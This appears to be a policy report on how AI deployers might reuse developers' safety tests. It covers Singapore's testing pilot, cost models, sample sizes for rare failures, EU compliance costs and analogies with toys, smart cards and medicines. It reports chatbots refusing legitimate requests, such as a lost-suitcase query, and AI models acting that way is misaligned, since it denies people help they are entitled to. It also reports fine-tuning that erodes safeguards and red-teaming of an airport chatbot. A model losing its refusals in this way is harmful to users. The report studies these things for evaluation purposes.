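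A foundation model trained on broad data may work better than a sepsis score in an unfamiliar hospital, but the two are supplied in much the same way. A supplier tests at a few sites and sells to hundreds. More than 100 organisations were still running the first sepsis model in August 2025.

### Further training

Further training by downstream developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even training on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less safe, and that other researchers have since observed the same when adapting models to biomedicine, finance and law. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the effect in two older open models after training on harmless datasets, including one of school mathematics problems, and examines training methods that limit the damage.

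A team that trains a model further may not notice that it has become less safe. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, includes many cases in which harmful behaviour returned after harmless further training, while image quality held steady or improved. A firm that checks only whether the retrained model does its new job better will conclude that the training succeeded. The developer's safety results describe the model before the change, so someone has to repeat the safety tests afterwards, and the developer may not know that the model was changed.

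### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out in practice how organisations should test applications. The pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. About half the organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions. The foundation's report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems*, describes their work.

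The rules excluded prototypes and any test of the foundation model alone. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those had only a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. A person checked or acted on the output in 12 of the 17. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients, a coding assistant and software that screens job applicants.

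The deployers began by choosing which risks to test. They most often chose inaccurate or incomplete output, which was tested for 15 applications, followed by content safety and breaches of rules specific to the use, with nine applications each. The specific concerns depended heavily on the setting. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview, the recruitment firm, measured whether its tool favoured applicants of one sex or race.

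Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications that outsiders would use. These benchmarks can't measure whether a chatbot answers correctly from a company's private documents. Most testers needed questions written for the application, and 13 of the 17 participants had serious trouble finding or producing suitable ones. Historical records were often scarce or lacked the labels needed for automated marking. Several teams used language models to write realistic questions, while others altered real ones. For an anti-money-laundering assistant, the testing firm Resaro took 100 typical queries and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic.

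One firm tried thousands of times to get unsafe answers from Changi Airport's chatbot, and another invented a range of travellers and generated questions for each. The airport also wanted to know how often the chatbot refused requests that it was meant to handle and that its documents could answer. Many model tests count a refusal as a success, which is reasonable for a question about explosives but not for one about a lost suitcase.

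Changi General Hospital's test was more detailed. Its application reads medical reports, extracts the important facts and recommends a schedule of follow-up checks according to a standard guideline. The hospital and its tester, Softserve, began with the usual method, which is to score the final text against an expert's version, and added two checks. One compared the extracted facts with the correct facts. The other ran the extracted facts through the guideline's fixed decision tree and compared the result with the application's recommendation.

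Suppose a report mentions four polyps, and the guideline requires an earlier check-up for four than for two. If the application extracts two and recommends the later date, it has misread the report but followed the guideline. If it extracts four and still recommends the later date, it has read the report correctly but misapplied the guideline. Both errors are equally bad for the patient, but they need different fixes. A general score for summary quality might barely change with either error, since it may give the number of polyps no more weight than any other detail. Ordinary code could check both steps, which made the hospital less dependent on another language model's opinion.

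Most of the pilot's testers used a few hundred cases, because deciding what to test took much of the time. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total, and a few needed hundreds. The pilot is good evidence of how application testing works in practice and what slows it down. But the foundation did not ask to see the results, so the pilot doesn't show how many faults the tests found or how many of those the model's developer had missed. The participants were also volunteers, and deployers who volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most.

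### When sound parts combine badly

Changi's extra checks cover steps within one application. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the connections between parts need their own tests, particularly when different companies control the parts. They call the chain of effects a cascade.

The main example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies them together as a crisis. The employer's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a reply suited to someone in crisis. The system has turned a passing complaint into a formal report, even though the model responded appropriately to its input. Testing the model alone would reveal no fault, and the classifier might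 also do well on its own test set.

Testing the whole application could reveal the problem if a tester thought to pose as an employee who was tired but otherwise fine. But Neumann and Singh point out that such a test may reveal a failure without showing where it occurred. The employer can't see inside the classifier, and the classifier's supplier doesn't know that its output triggers a report. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An application with five parts, each available in three versions, has 243 possible configurations, and an agent that picks its own tools as it works may create one that nobody listed.

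Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument without an experiment, so they can't say how common these failures are. The document studies partly support them, since a fairly safe model combined with harmless text sometimes produced unsafe answers. Knowing that the finished application fails may be enough for many purposes. Goh and colleagues deliberately test only the inputs and outputs of GovTech's chatbots, because users see only those. Tracing a fault takes more access, and testers of four of the pilot's applications lacked a detailed record of what happened inside them.

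### Small tests and rare failures

Advocates of upstream testing could accept all these results but still object that application tests are too small to find the failures that matter most. A few hundred cases will usually reveal an error that affects one answer in 20, but they will usually miss an omitted allergy that occurs once in 10,000 summaries. A tester would need about 92,000 cases to be 99.99% sure of seeing that omission at least once.

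Automation lets testers run more cases. Two of the pilot's testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. GovTech compiled 35,200 prompts for its two chatbots, but 33,600 of these came from applying attack templates to the other 1,600, an average of 21 variations on each. An unusual danger missing from the original 1,600 would probably be missing from the variations too.

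Large tests also need automatic judges, and the judges disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between three widely used judges on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of judges scored between 0.47 and 0.66. Averaged over many answers, the judges' results showed similar trends, which is good enough for comparing two models. It is less adequate for finding one disastrous answer in 10,000, because the judge may pass it.

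Wong and colleagues could assess 227,091 encounters because the sepsis model scores every patient and the hospital's records later show, at least approximately, who developed sepsis. A written summary can't be checked automatically in this way. Someone has to read the patient's chart, and few deployers can pay doctors to read 100,000 charts.

Application testers may also leave out the most severe dangers on purpose. Goh and colleagues advise organisations to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms, such as a chatbot giving unqualified medical advice, and say that thinking about existential risk gives them little practical guidance. That is sensible for a government chatbot, but it leaves the weapons tests to the developer. Goh and colleagues say their tests should complement the developers' evaluations, and acknowledge that better application testing could shift the burden away from the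 developers.

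## What testing costs and when repetition is wasteful

Either the developer or the deployers could run many of the tests described so far, such as the safety questions that GovTech put to its chatbots. If every deployer runs them, they may repeat the same work thousands of times. How much of that repetition is wasteful depends on what the tests cost and whether one party's result holds for the others.

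### A simple cost model

Let N deployers build on the same model. Testing the model takes F hours, and testing one application takes v hours. If the developer tests the model once and each deployer tests only its own application, the total is F + Nv hours. If every deployer tests both the model and its own application, the total is N(F + v) hours. The difference, (N − 1)F hours, is the time spent repeating the model test.

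A reasonable value for v is 75 hours, since many of the tests in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours. For illustration, assume there are 1,000 deployers and the model test takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If the model test is done once, the total is 2,000 + 1,000 × 75 = 77,000 hours. If each deployer repeats it, the total is 1,000 × 2,075 = 2,075,000 hours, about 27 times as much.

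When deployers don't repeat the model test, application tests take up 75,000 of the 77,000 hours. Shortening the developer's test would therefore save little time. Halving it would save 1,000 hours, while cutting two hours from each application test would save 2,000.

If the developer releases four versions of the model a year and everyone repeats their tests each time, the totals rise to 308,000 and 8.3 million hours. Deployers can probably spend less time than that, because they can reuse their test questions and their decisions about what to test. If this preparation takes 60 of the 75 hours, a deployer could test four versions in 60 + 4 × 15 = 120 hours instead of 300.

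The saving also depends on the developer's results holding in each application. If a fraction q of them doesn't hold, and each deployer repeats that part of the model test, the total becomes F + N(v + qF). At q = 10%, the total is 277,000 hours, more than three times the original 77,000 but still far below two million. Because the model test is so large, a q of only 3.75% doubles each deployer's work.

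This assumes that deployers know which results to repeat, and often they don't, as Qwen's drop in the safety ranking showed. They then have to pay for some kind of check or accept the risk, and the formula includes neither the cost of the check nor the risk.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission commissioned before proposing the AI Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) take both sides on how well upstream results carry over. When a firm buys an AI system and puts it into a product unchanged, they think it would be cheaper for the upstream developer to have the system certified, because the developer might sell the same system to other customers. Elsewhere they expect an upstream certificate to bring the buyer minimal benefit, since an advanced product usually needs further data to fit the system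 to its purpose. In this report's terms, they assume a q near zero in the first case and near one in the second, and each could be right for a different product.

### When a second test is worth paying for

Testers miss things, so repeating a test can be useful. If each tester has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, independently of the others, two testers have a 51% chance of finding it between them. Five have a chance of 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. The gains shrink quickly, as the second tester adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds only about seven.

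In the example above, five independent tests of the model would take 10,000 hours instead of 2,000. This would raise the total time by about 10%, from 77,000 to 85,000 hours, and nearly triple the chance of finding the flaw, so a few repetitions are worthwhile. Having the other 995 deployers test the model as well would be wasteful, because it would take a further 1.99 million hours and raise that chance by at most 17 percentage points.

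But testers who all use the same public benchmark aren't independent. If they ask the same questions and mark the answers in the same way, the fifth tester will mostly find what the first found. In a milder case, the testers all miss the same 40% of flaws, and each finds half of the rest. A single tester still finds 30% of all flaws, but five find only 58%, and no number of testers will find more than 60%.

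Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions a flaw in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the benchmark's original form, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Five teams testing five serious agents on it could all have gotten scores inflated by the same flaw.

Testers may also share a weakness in the language models they use to mark answers. In the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot, Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge model from the same family as the application's model may be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. Two testers who ask different questions but use the same judge could therefore make the same mistakes.

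A tester may also need to repeat its own test, because AI systems don't always respond the same way. According to Hugging Face, an agent's success rate on τ-bench can drop from 60% in one run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, and the runs were independent, the agent would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of tasks. The agent must therefore be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't reveal.

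### Tests that no single deployer will pay for

Left to themselves, deployers may also test the shared model too little. Suppose a flaw will create 100 hours of work for each of the 1,000 deployers, or 100,000 hours in total, unless someone finds it first. A test with a 30% chance of finding it takes 2,000 hours and saves the group an average of 30,000. Each further independent test saves 70% as much as the one before. The eighth saves almost 2,500 hours and the ninth about 1,700, so the group should run eight.

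For any one deployer, though, the first test is worth only 0.3 × 100 = 30 hours, a thousandth of the total benefit. No deployer will spend 2,000 hours to save 30, so each waits for somebody else to run the test. Economists call this a public-goods problem.

If the deployers split the work of eight tests, each would contribute 16 hours and avoid an expected loss of about 94 hours. Getting them all to contribute would be hard, because the developer's correction would also help those who hadn't. A very large deployer might act alone, but one that bore a tenth of the total losses would find only two tests worth running. The developer can spread the cost over all its customers through its prices, which is a reason to have it do the testing even if one doubts its motives.

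Too little testing is less of a problem for application tests, because a deployer gets much of the benefit of finding faults in its own product. The deployer may still test too little if patients or job applicants bear losses that it doesn't count.

Testers also have little reason to publish the records that would save others from repeating their work. A Hugging Face article describes an AI company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run some of the same benchmarks on some of the same models. They typically publish one accuracy figure and leave out the prompts, settings and individual answers that the next team would need. The article recommends a common format called Every Eval Ever. This makes sharing easier, but somebody still has to prepare the records, mostly for other people's benefit.

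### Sample sizes for rare failures

Some tests are too large for one deployer to run. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance of missing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have confidence C of seeing at least one failure, a tester sets this chance equal to 1 − C and solves for the number of cases needed, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

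| Failure rate | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% confidence | Cases for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | about 9,200 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | about 92,000 |

If a tester runs 299 cases, a typical number in the Singapore pilot, and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

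Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes in the AI Verify Foundation's report that 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. The correct figure is ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999), or about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. Mohiuddin may have used the number of prompts that produces one such failure on average. His figure is roughly right for a failure ten times as common. The correct number strengthens his conclusion that testers can't rely on brute force, since ten risk categories would take about 920,000 prompts.

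Even 92,000 is a low estimate, because the formula assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic judge detects only half of the failures, the tester needs about 184,000 cases. If people read the answers instead, at two minutes each, 92,000 cases take more than 3,000 hours, about 41 times as long as a 75-hour application test.

A thousand deployers could split this reading into 92 cases each, about three hours of work, if their applications shared the fault and someone pooled the results. Pooling does not help find a fault that exists in only one application.

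### What evaluations cost to run

The cost of running AI models and agents through benchmarks varies enormously. Hugging Face collected the figures below, which cover computing and, where relevant, automated marking, but not the labour of designing the tests.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model on 42 sets of tasks | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
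| MLE-bench | One agent's attempts at 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent's attempts to replicate 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 |

Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard in the last row, compares agents under standard conditions. Its $40,000 cost is about $500 per model per benchmark. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000, and the Princeton team has stopped adding new models while it works on reliability. An independent researcher has reproduced the evaluation for $46,000. A first reproduction may well be worth the money because it could expose errors in the original, but each further one would be worth less.

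For simple question sets, testers can cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best general method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because every task is a long series of steps. Smaller tests are also less useful for safety, because a small sample may leave out the one question that produces a dangerous answer.

Agent results may also carry over badly from one product to another, because the score depends on the software around the model. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the Princeton University team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with the team's own. Corrections to the grading explained part of the gain. A deployer whose agent software differs from the developer's should therefore expect a high q.

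The AI Verify Foundation thought the computing costs of testing products in the Singapore pilot had not been significant, though participants reported them inconsistently. Testing the leading agents thoroughly costs outsiders much more. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000, and warns that such prices could leave reliable evaluation largely to the companies that build the models.

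### The European compliance estimates

Most cost figures for the EU's AI Act go back to a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues, which estimated the cost of meeting the rules then planned for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their reference system cost €170,000 to develop, and compliance would cost up to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. The compliance cost included 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, some extra staff, and purchases such as outside security testing.

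Only part of this cost is for testing. The robustness and accuracy requirement accounted for €10,733, including about 79 hours of routine staff work, and the rest went on training data, records, user information and human oversight. Many firms would also do some of the work without a law. Renda and colleagues therefore reduced the average to €18,629 by 2025, although they largely assumed the size of this reduction.

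A firm might also have to pay a notified body, an organisation authorised by an EU state to check products against legal requirements. Renda and colleagues put the cost of having one product examined at €23,000, including the firm's own paperwork, or €16,800 if the product needed another assessment anyway. Experts at their workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists and that testing would cost more than the study assumed. They also said notified bodies for medical devices rarely examined individual software products in this way, partly because nobody could test software exhaustively.

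The alternative was an assessment of the firm's quality management system, its documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. For a firm of 100 people without such a system, setting one up and getting a first product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,050. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. Either would then spend €71,400 a year on upkeep. One expert at Philips provided these figures, drawing on his experience with medical devices. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at the workshop considered them the most realistic.

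Critics of the Act used the study to produce much larger estimates. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost at up to €400,000 for a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only a firm with no quality management system would bear the full set-up cost. It also objected that the €31 billion figure seemed to apply the 17% to all AI spending, although the study had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk.

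CEPS is right that neither figure describes the typical case. But it suggests that Mueller's €400,000 came from adding the set-up cost to a year's upkeep, and implies that this misuses the study. The study itself adds the two, putting the first-year total for a 100-person firm starting from nothing at €264,400 to €401,450. The Commission left these costs out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most AI developers already had such systems in place, so including the cost would be "misleading".

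The Commission was still using its 2021 cost estimates in late 2025. According to a European Union staff document from that November, costs would be about 34% higher without harmonised standards, the agreed technical methods for showing compliance. This figure comes from a survey with 44 responses, and it seems too low even on the survey's own evidence. Using the midpoint of each answer band, and 80% for the top one, the average is 34% only if the 40% of respondents who named no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding those respondents, it is about 57%. Standards are another shared cost, because without them each firm has to work out for itself what to test and how.

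### The burden on small firms

Much of the cost of a quality management system is the same whatever the size of the firm. Renda and colleagues treat about half of the set-up cost, and all of the annual upkeep, as fixed. By their formula, a ten-person firm setting up a system from scratch would pay about €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, or up to €25,000 per employee. A firm of 100 would pay at most about €4,000 per employee. The smaller firm could pay more for the system than the €170,000 it had spent developing its product.

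The application test is easier to afford. Its 75 hours would cost €15,000 at €200 an hour, the study's rate for outside security testers, though updates would add to this. If the same firm also had to spend 2,000 hours testing the foundation model, it would need the equivalent of another full-time employee, assuming it could find someone able to do the work. Requiring every deployer to test both would therefore favour large ones.

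A small firm that buys a finished, certified product is better off than one that builds its own, because it pays for compliance only through the price. Some people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated systems altogether. Workshop participants suggested platforms where small firms could share the cost of quality systems, and pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms.

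The EU has since eased some of the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) accepted that smaller firms bore a disproportionate burden, and proposed changes that it expected to save €297 million to €433 million. The resulting law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Little of the expected saving was on testing. According to the European Union staff document, about €223 million a year would come from dropping a duty to train staff in AI. Simpler documentation would save a firm just above the size limit for small and medium-sized businesses about €2,000 per high-risk system.

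Companies' main difficulty may be the overlap between EU laws rather than the AI Act itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on interviews with companies, found that they struggled most with overlapping laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery. Small and medium-sized firms often had trouble working out which rules applied and how to show compliance with several at once. A firm that has to present the same test results in different forms to satisfy two laws pays more without learning anything new about its product.

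## When a deployer can rely on the developer's tests

A developer's test result saves a deployer work only if it also holds for the deployer's product. Other industries have long had to decide when a manufacturer may accept a supplier's test of a part and when it must test the finished product. American rules for toys and medicines and the international scheme for smart cards differ on this, but all of them require a manufacturer that skips the test to do something else instead.

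### Toys and their paint

In 2007 companies recalled tens of millions of children's products, including many toys with lead paint. Congress responded with a law requiring independent laboratories to test children's products before sale. A toy maker that used the same red paint on 50 toys could have had to pay for 50 tests of it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the law, therefore issued *Conditions and Requirements for Relying on Component Part Testing or Certification* (2011, 16 CFR Part 1109), a rule that sets out when a manufacturer may rely on somebody else's test of a part.

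Suppose a company makes wooden cars and buys its paint. The supplier sends a sample to a CPSC-accepted laboratory. The sample must be "identical in all material respects" to the paint on the cars, meaning no difference between them could affect compliance. The laboratory can dry the paint on any surface and scrape it off, because only its composition matters.

The supplier then gives the toy maker a file listing the paint and the batch, the safety rules and test methods, the dates, the measured values and who ran the test. The laboratory attests that it followed the required procedures, and the supplier attests that it took care to protect the paint from contamination. The toy maker must also be able to trace the paint to every party that ordered or ran a test on it. Everyone keeps these records for five years.

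The toy maker has to use due care, meaning the care a prudent and competent person in the same business would use. It reviews the file and deals with any doubts before issuing its own certificate. If it doesn't, CPSC will treat it as having no valid certificate. It must also make sure its own machines don't add lead after the test. A supplier that chooses to certify its paint takes on a manufacturer's legal responsibilities for the paint's compliance.

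Some requirements apply only to the finished toy. In an example from CPSC's guidance, a company that moulds toys from coloured plastic pellets can rely on a lead test of the pellets, but it must test the toy itself for small parts that a child could choke on. If there is any doubt about whether testing a component is enough, the rule requires a test of the finished product.

The same distinction determines what to test again after a change. If the maker of the wooden cars changes paint suppliers, it needs to test only the new paint. If it changes axle suppliers, it may have to test the whole car again, because a different axle could come loose.

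A company may also rely on a test of the complete product. A foreign manufacturer can have a toy tested once and give the results to every American importer. Epic could likewise test its chart summariser with the standard prompt and give the results to the hospitals that use that prompt. But unlike the toy, which importers sell unchanged, the summariser is used with different records and readers at each hospital.

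### Whether a market in tested parts would form

CPSC commissioner Anne Northup had been the leading advocate of letting suppliers certify parts, but she voted against the final rule. In her statement, attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2011), she explained that she wanted certificates to have "currency". Each company would pass them on with the parts, and the last company would rely on all of them. For this to work, a company that reasonably relied on a false certificate had to be safe from liability, and checking certificates had to cost less than repeating the tests.

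Northup thought the proposed rule met both requirements. The final version added that due care "does not permit willful ignorance". She considered this harmless because the law already applied that term only to people who had some reason to suspect a problem. She objected to the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, in which CPSC warned companies not to "purposely avoid knowing" about a partner's testing, a phrase with no settled legal meaning. In the preamble to a companion rule, CPSC said it expected importers to ensure that foreign manufacturers kept up their periodic tests. When Northup asked what this involved, CPSC's staff suggested that importers occasionally visit factories and test samples.

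Relying on certificates saves money only when checking the supplier of every part costs less than testing the toy. For a toy with 20 parts and a $2,000 test, that leaves less than $100 per part, which wouldn't pay for a trip to a factory in China. Northup expected companies to go back to testing finished products, and small companies to have no other option. Nancy Nord, who also voted against the rule, predicted that manufacturers would ignore it if it was too burdensome.

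Ten years later, CPSC's staff reviewed how the testing rules affected small businesses, and their *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107* suggests that Northup was too pessimistic. A small company with about 1,000 wooden toys and gifts had estimated in 2008 that testing would cost $1 million per cycle, but it brought the cost down to about $50,000 by testing parts. Another commenter reported that very small manufacturers relied heavily on their suppliers' tests and could not have stayed in business without them.

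The rule helped other companies much less. An importer found that testing a handmade German doll would still cost at least $2,350, or $23.50 per doll if it sold 100. Makers of custom cribs still had to test each new structure, and some left the market. The wooden toy company had dropped many low-volume products because of testing costs and now mostly designed additions to existing products, so that the new and old items could share tests. It also had trouble getting an online retailer to accept tests of parts, and CPSC can't make retailers accept them.

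The staff recommended no changes to the rule, although they thought some small companies needed better guidance. One had asked to use recent test reports from paint suppliers, which the rule already allowed. The review received only five comments, though it also drew on some from earlier consultations. The $1 million was a forecast. The review shows that some companies buy and sell tested parts, but not how many suppliers offer them or how many buyers have given up.

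CPSC's current guidance is more flexible than Northup feared. It requires at least one active step to check that a test report is valid, and allows for less checking of a trusted supplier than of a new one. It still lists factory visits and spot checks as options, so a cautious company may do more than it needs to. CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025) has since introduced electronic filing of certificates with customs, which took effect for most imports in July 2026.

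### A chip inside a smart card

A bank card may contain a chip from one company and software from another. Attackers can exploit a weakness in either, or in the way they work together. Laboratories evaluate many smart cards under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. Its procedure for composite evaluation lets a laboratory evaluate a card without repeating the full evaluation of a chip that already has a certificate.

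A laboratory evaluates the chip first. For example, it might measure how much power the chip uses while working with a secret key, and try to work out the key from the pattern. If the chip passes, a certification body issues a certificate. The laboratory's full report contains design secrets, so the laboratory writes a separate report for whoever will evaluate the card. That report covers the attacks the laboratory tried, how well the chip resisted them, and which protections the card's software must provide. The chip maker also gives the software company instructions, such as running a sensitive calculation twice to detect tampering.

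The card's evaluator checks that the card contains the certified version of the chip and that the software follows the instructions. The evaluator then attacks the complete card, using the chip report to decide where to look rather than repeating the whole chip evaluation. If the chip report is more than 18 months old, the chip normally needs a fresh assessment, because attackers find new methods even when the chip stays the same.

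Reusing test results can also spread a mistake. In 2017 researchers showed that they could work out secret keys generated by a software library on certified Infineon chips. Evaluators who had relied on the chips' certification had accepted this flaw too. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of it.

### Medicines and the test nobody may skip

American drug makers can rely on a supplier for most tests of an ingredient, but they must do one themselves. The federal regulation *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* (21 CFR 211.84) requires a manufacturer to hold back every lot of an ingredient until its quality control unit releases it. The manufacturer takes samples from each shipment, and the number depends partly on how much the ingredient varies and on the supplier's record.

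The manufacturer then runs at least one test to confirm the ingredient's identity, for example that a drum labelled glycerine contains glycerine. For purity, strength and quality, it may accept the supplier's report, as long as it validates the supplier's results at suitable intervals. The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains in training slides that a supplier's certificate may be enough for some attributes, "but never for identity". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Retesting of approved components, drug product containers, and closures* also requires manufacturers to retest ingredients when necessary, for instance after long storage or exposure to heat.

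In 2006 a doctor in Panama noticed unexplained kidney failure in several patients who had taken cough syrup contaminated with diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The Medicine Maker reports that at least 100 people died. The syrup's manufacturer believed the ingredient was glycerine, reportedly labelled 99.5% pure. The ingredient had left China as "TD glycerine" and passed through a network of distributors. Somebody altered the certificate on the way, and nobody asked what "TD" meant or tested the contents.

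The American rule didn't apply in Panama, but an identity test that could distinguish glycerine from diethylene glycol would probably have kept the syrup off the market. Similar poisonings have continued. In 2022, contaminated syrups from India were linked to the deaths of 70 children in Gambia and 18 in Uzbekistan, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals. Its report on FDA guidance for high-risk ingredients lists manufacturers' reliance on suppliers' certificates among the most common reasons for such incidents.

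### Five conditions for reuse

A test result describes one version of a component, under certain conditions, on a certain date. A manufacturer that wants to apply it to a finished product has to know that these still match and that the result is genuine. Taken together, the rules for toys, cards and medicines suggest five conditions:

1. The product contains the version of the component that the supplier tested.
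2. The test covered the conditions in which the product uses the component.
3. The manufacturer, or an evaluator acting for it, can see the evidence behind the result.
4. The recipient checks at least part of that evidence.
5. Somebody tests again after a change that could affect the result.

The industries differ in how strictly they apply these. A toy maker can sometimes meet the fourth by reading the file and following up on anything odd, while a drug maker has to test every lot in a laboratory. The stricter check makes sense for medicines because the paperwork may be forged and a substituted ingredient can kill many people before anyone notices.

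### Whether the deployer has the tested version

Many AI developers let customers choose between a dated version of a model and a general name that always leads to the latest one. Choosing the dated version, known as pinning, lets a deployer use the same version that the developer's test report covers.

A model can change overnight if the deployer hasn't pinned a version. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Such a change could affect the many businesses that instruct a model to work in a particular way, even though few need to identify prime numbers. A deployer using the model's general name would have moved to the June version automatically.

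A pinned model can still behave differently if the developer changes the systems that run it. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations hadn't detected the decline users were reporting. Some customers got behavior that differed from what Anthropic had tested, even though they had pinned a version.

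The developer's report may also describe a slightly different model from the one the deployer uses, as with the compressed versions of Llama 4 and the near-final version of Grok 4 Fast that xAI tested. The toy rule allows a tested sample to differ from the product in ways that can't affect compliance, and a chemist can say in advance that the shape of a paint sample won't change its lead content. Without testing, nobody can be as sure that compressing a model leaves its refusals unchanged.

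Pinning a model version works only until the developer retires it. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. NYU Langone spent six weeks on just the prompt for its hospital tool, so a hospital that waited for such notice before starting on a replacement would have little time left to test it.

### Whether the test covered the deployer's use

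Meta says it tested Llama 4 with up to five images, which is a good example of a clear condition. A deployer that needs three images can rely on the result, while one that needs ten knows it has to run its own tests. Most conditions are harder to write down, because the developer would have to describe the instructions, documents, tools and users for which each result holds, and it usually doesn't know where the limits are.

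The toy rule allows a test before assembly only if assembly cannot make the part or the toy fail. Many AI safety results would not meet this requirement. The smaller Llama 3 model, for example, became far less safe once An and colleagues gave it Wikipedia paragraphs. Even if the developer had accurately reported the model's good score without documents, a firm adding document search would have been wrong to rely on it.

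Average scores can also hide the result that matters to a deployer. CPSC addresses this problem in lead tests, where laboratories may combine several materials in one sample. Its guidance describes a doll made of three plastics, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a sample containing 40 parts per million of lead. The laboratory has to test further because all the lead could be in the third plastic, which would then contain 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 parts per million, twice the limit of 100.

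An overall safety score can hide a high failure rate in one subject. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the questions in a test, and 5% of the questions are about medicine. If all the unsafe answers were medical, the model would be failing 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 20% of the medical questions. The true figure may well be far lower, but a hospital that sees only the overall score can't rule out 20%. Developers could solve this with little effort by publishing the results and the number of questions for each subject.

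Results about what a model can do are generally easier to reuse than results about what it refuses to do. If the developer's testers remove the safeguards, provide good tools, make many attempts and still can't get useful help with a weapon, an ordinary chatbot built on the model probably won't provide it either, because its users will have fewer advantages than the testers did. This reasoning fails if the deployer adds specialist data or trains the model further. A refusal rate has no comparable safety margin, because the deployer's instructions may weaken the refusals.

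### What developers document and what deployers can check

Developers publish many of their test results in model cards, which some companies call system cards. These often explain why a test was run, but they often give the result only as a percentage. A deployer can't tell from the percentage whether the test questions resembled those its customers ask, or whether it would have graded the answers the same way.

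Developers vary widely in how open they are, and openness doesn't always improve over time. In Stanford's transparency index for foundation model developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index had changed its criteria and some of the companies it scored. EU law requires developers to give certain information to firms that build on their models, but that information may not be enough for a deployer to reuse the developer's tests.

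Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Publishing the questions from a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and later models might train on them. Composite evaluation handles a similar problem by giving the card's evaluator a confidential report. METR's access to Anthropic's unpublished data is the nearest equivalent in AI so far, but METR was assessing catastrophic risk and the pace of AI research. A bank would also need someone to examine the evidence on leaks of customer data or bad investment advice.

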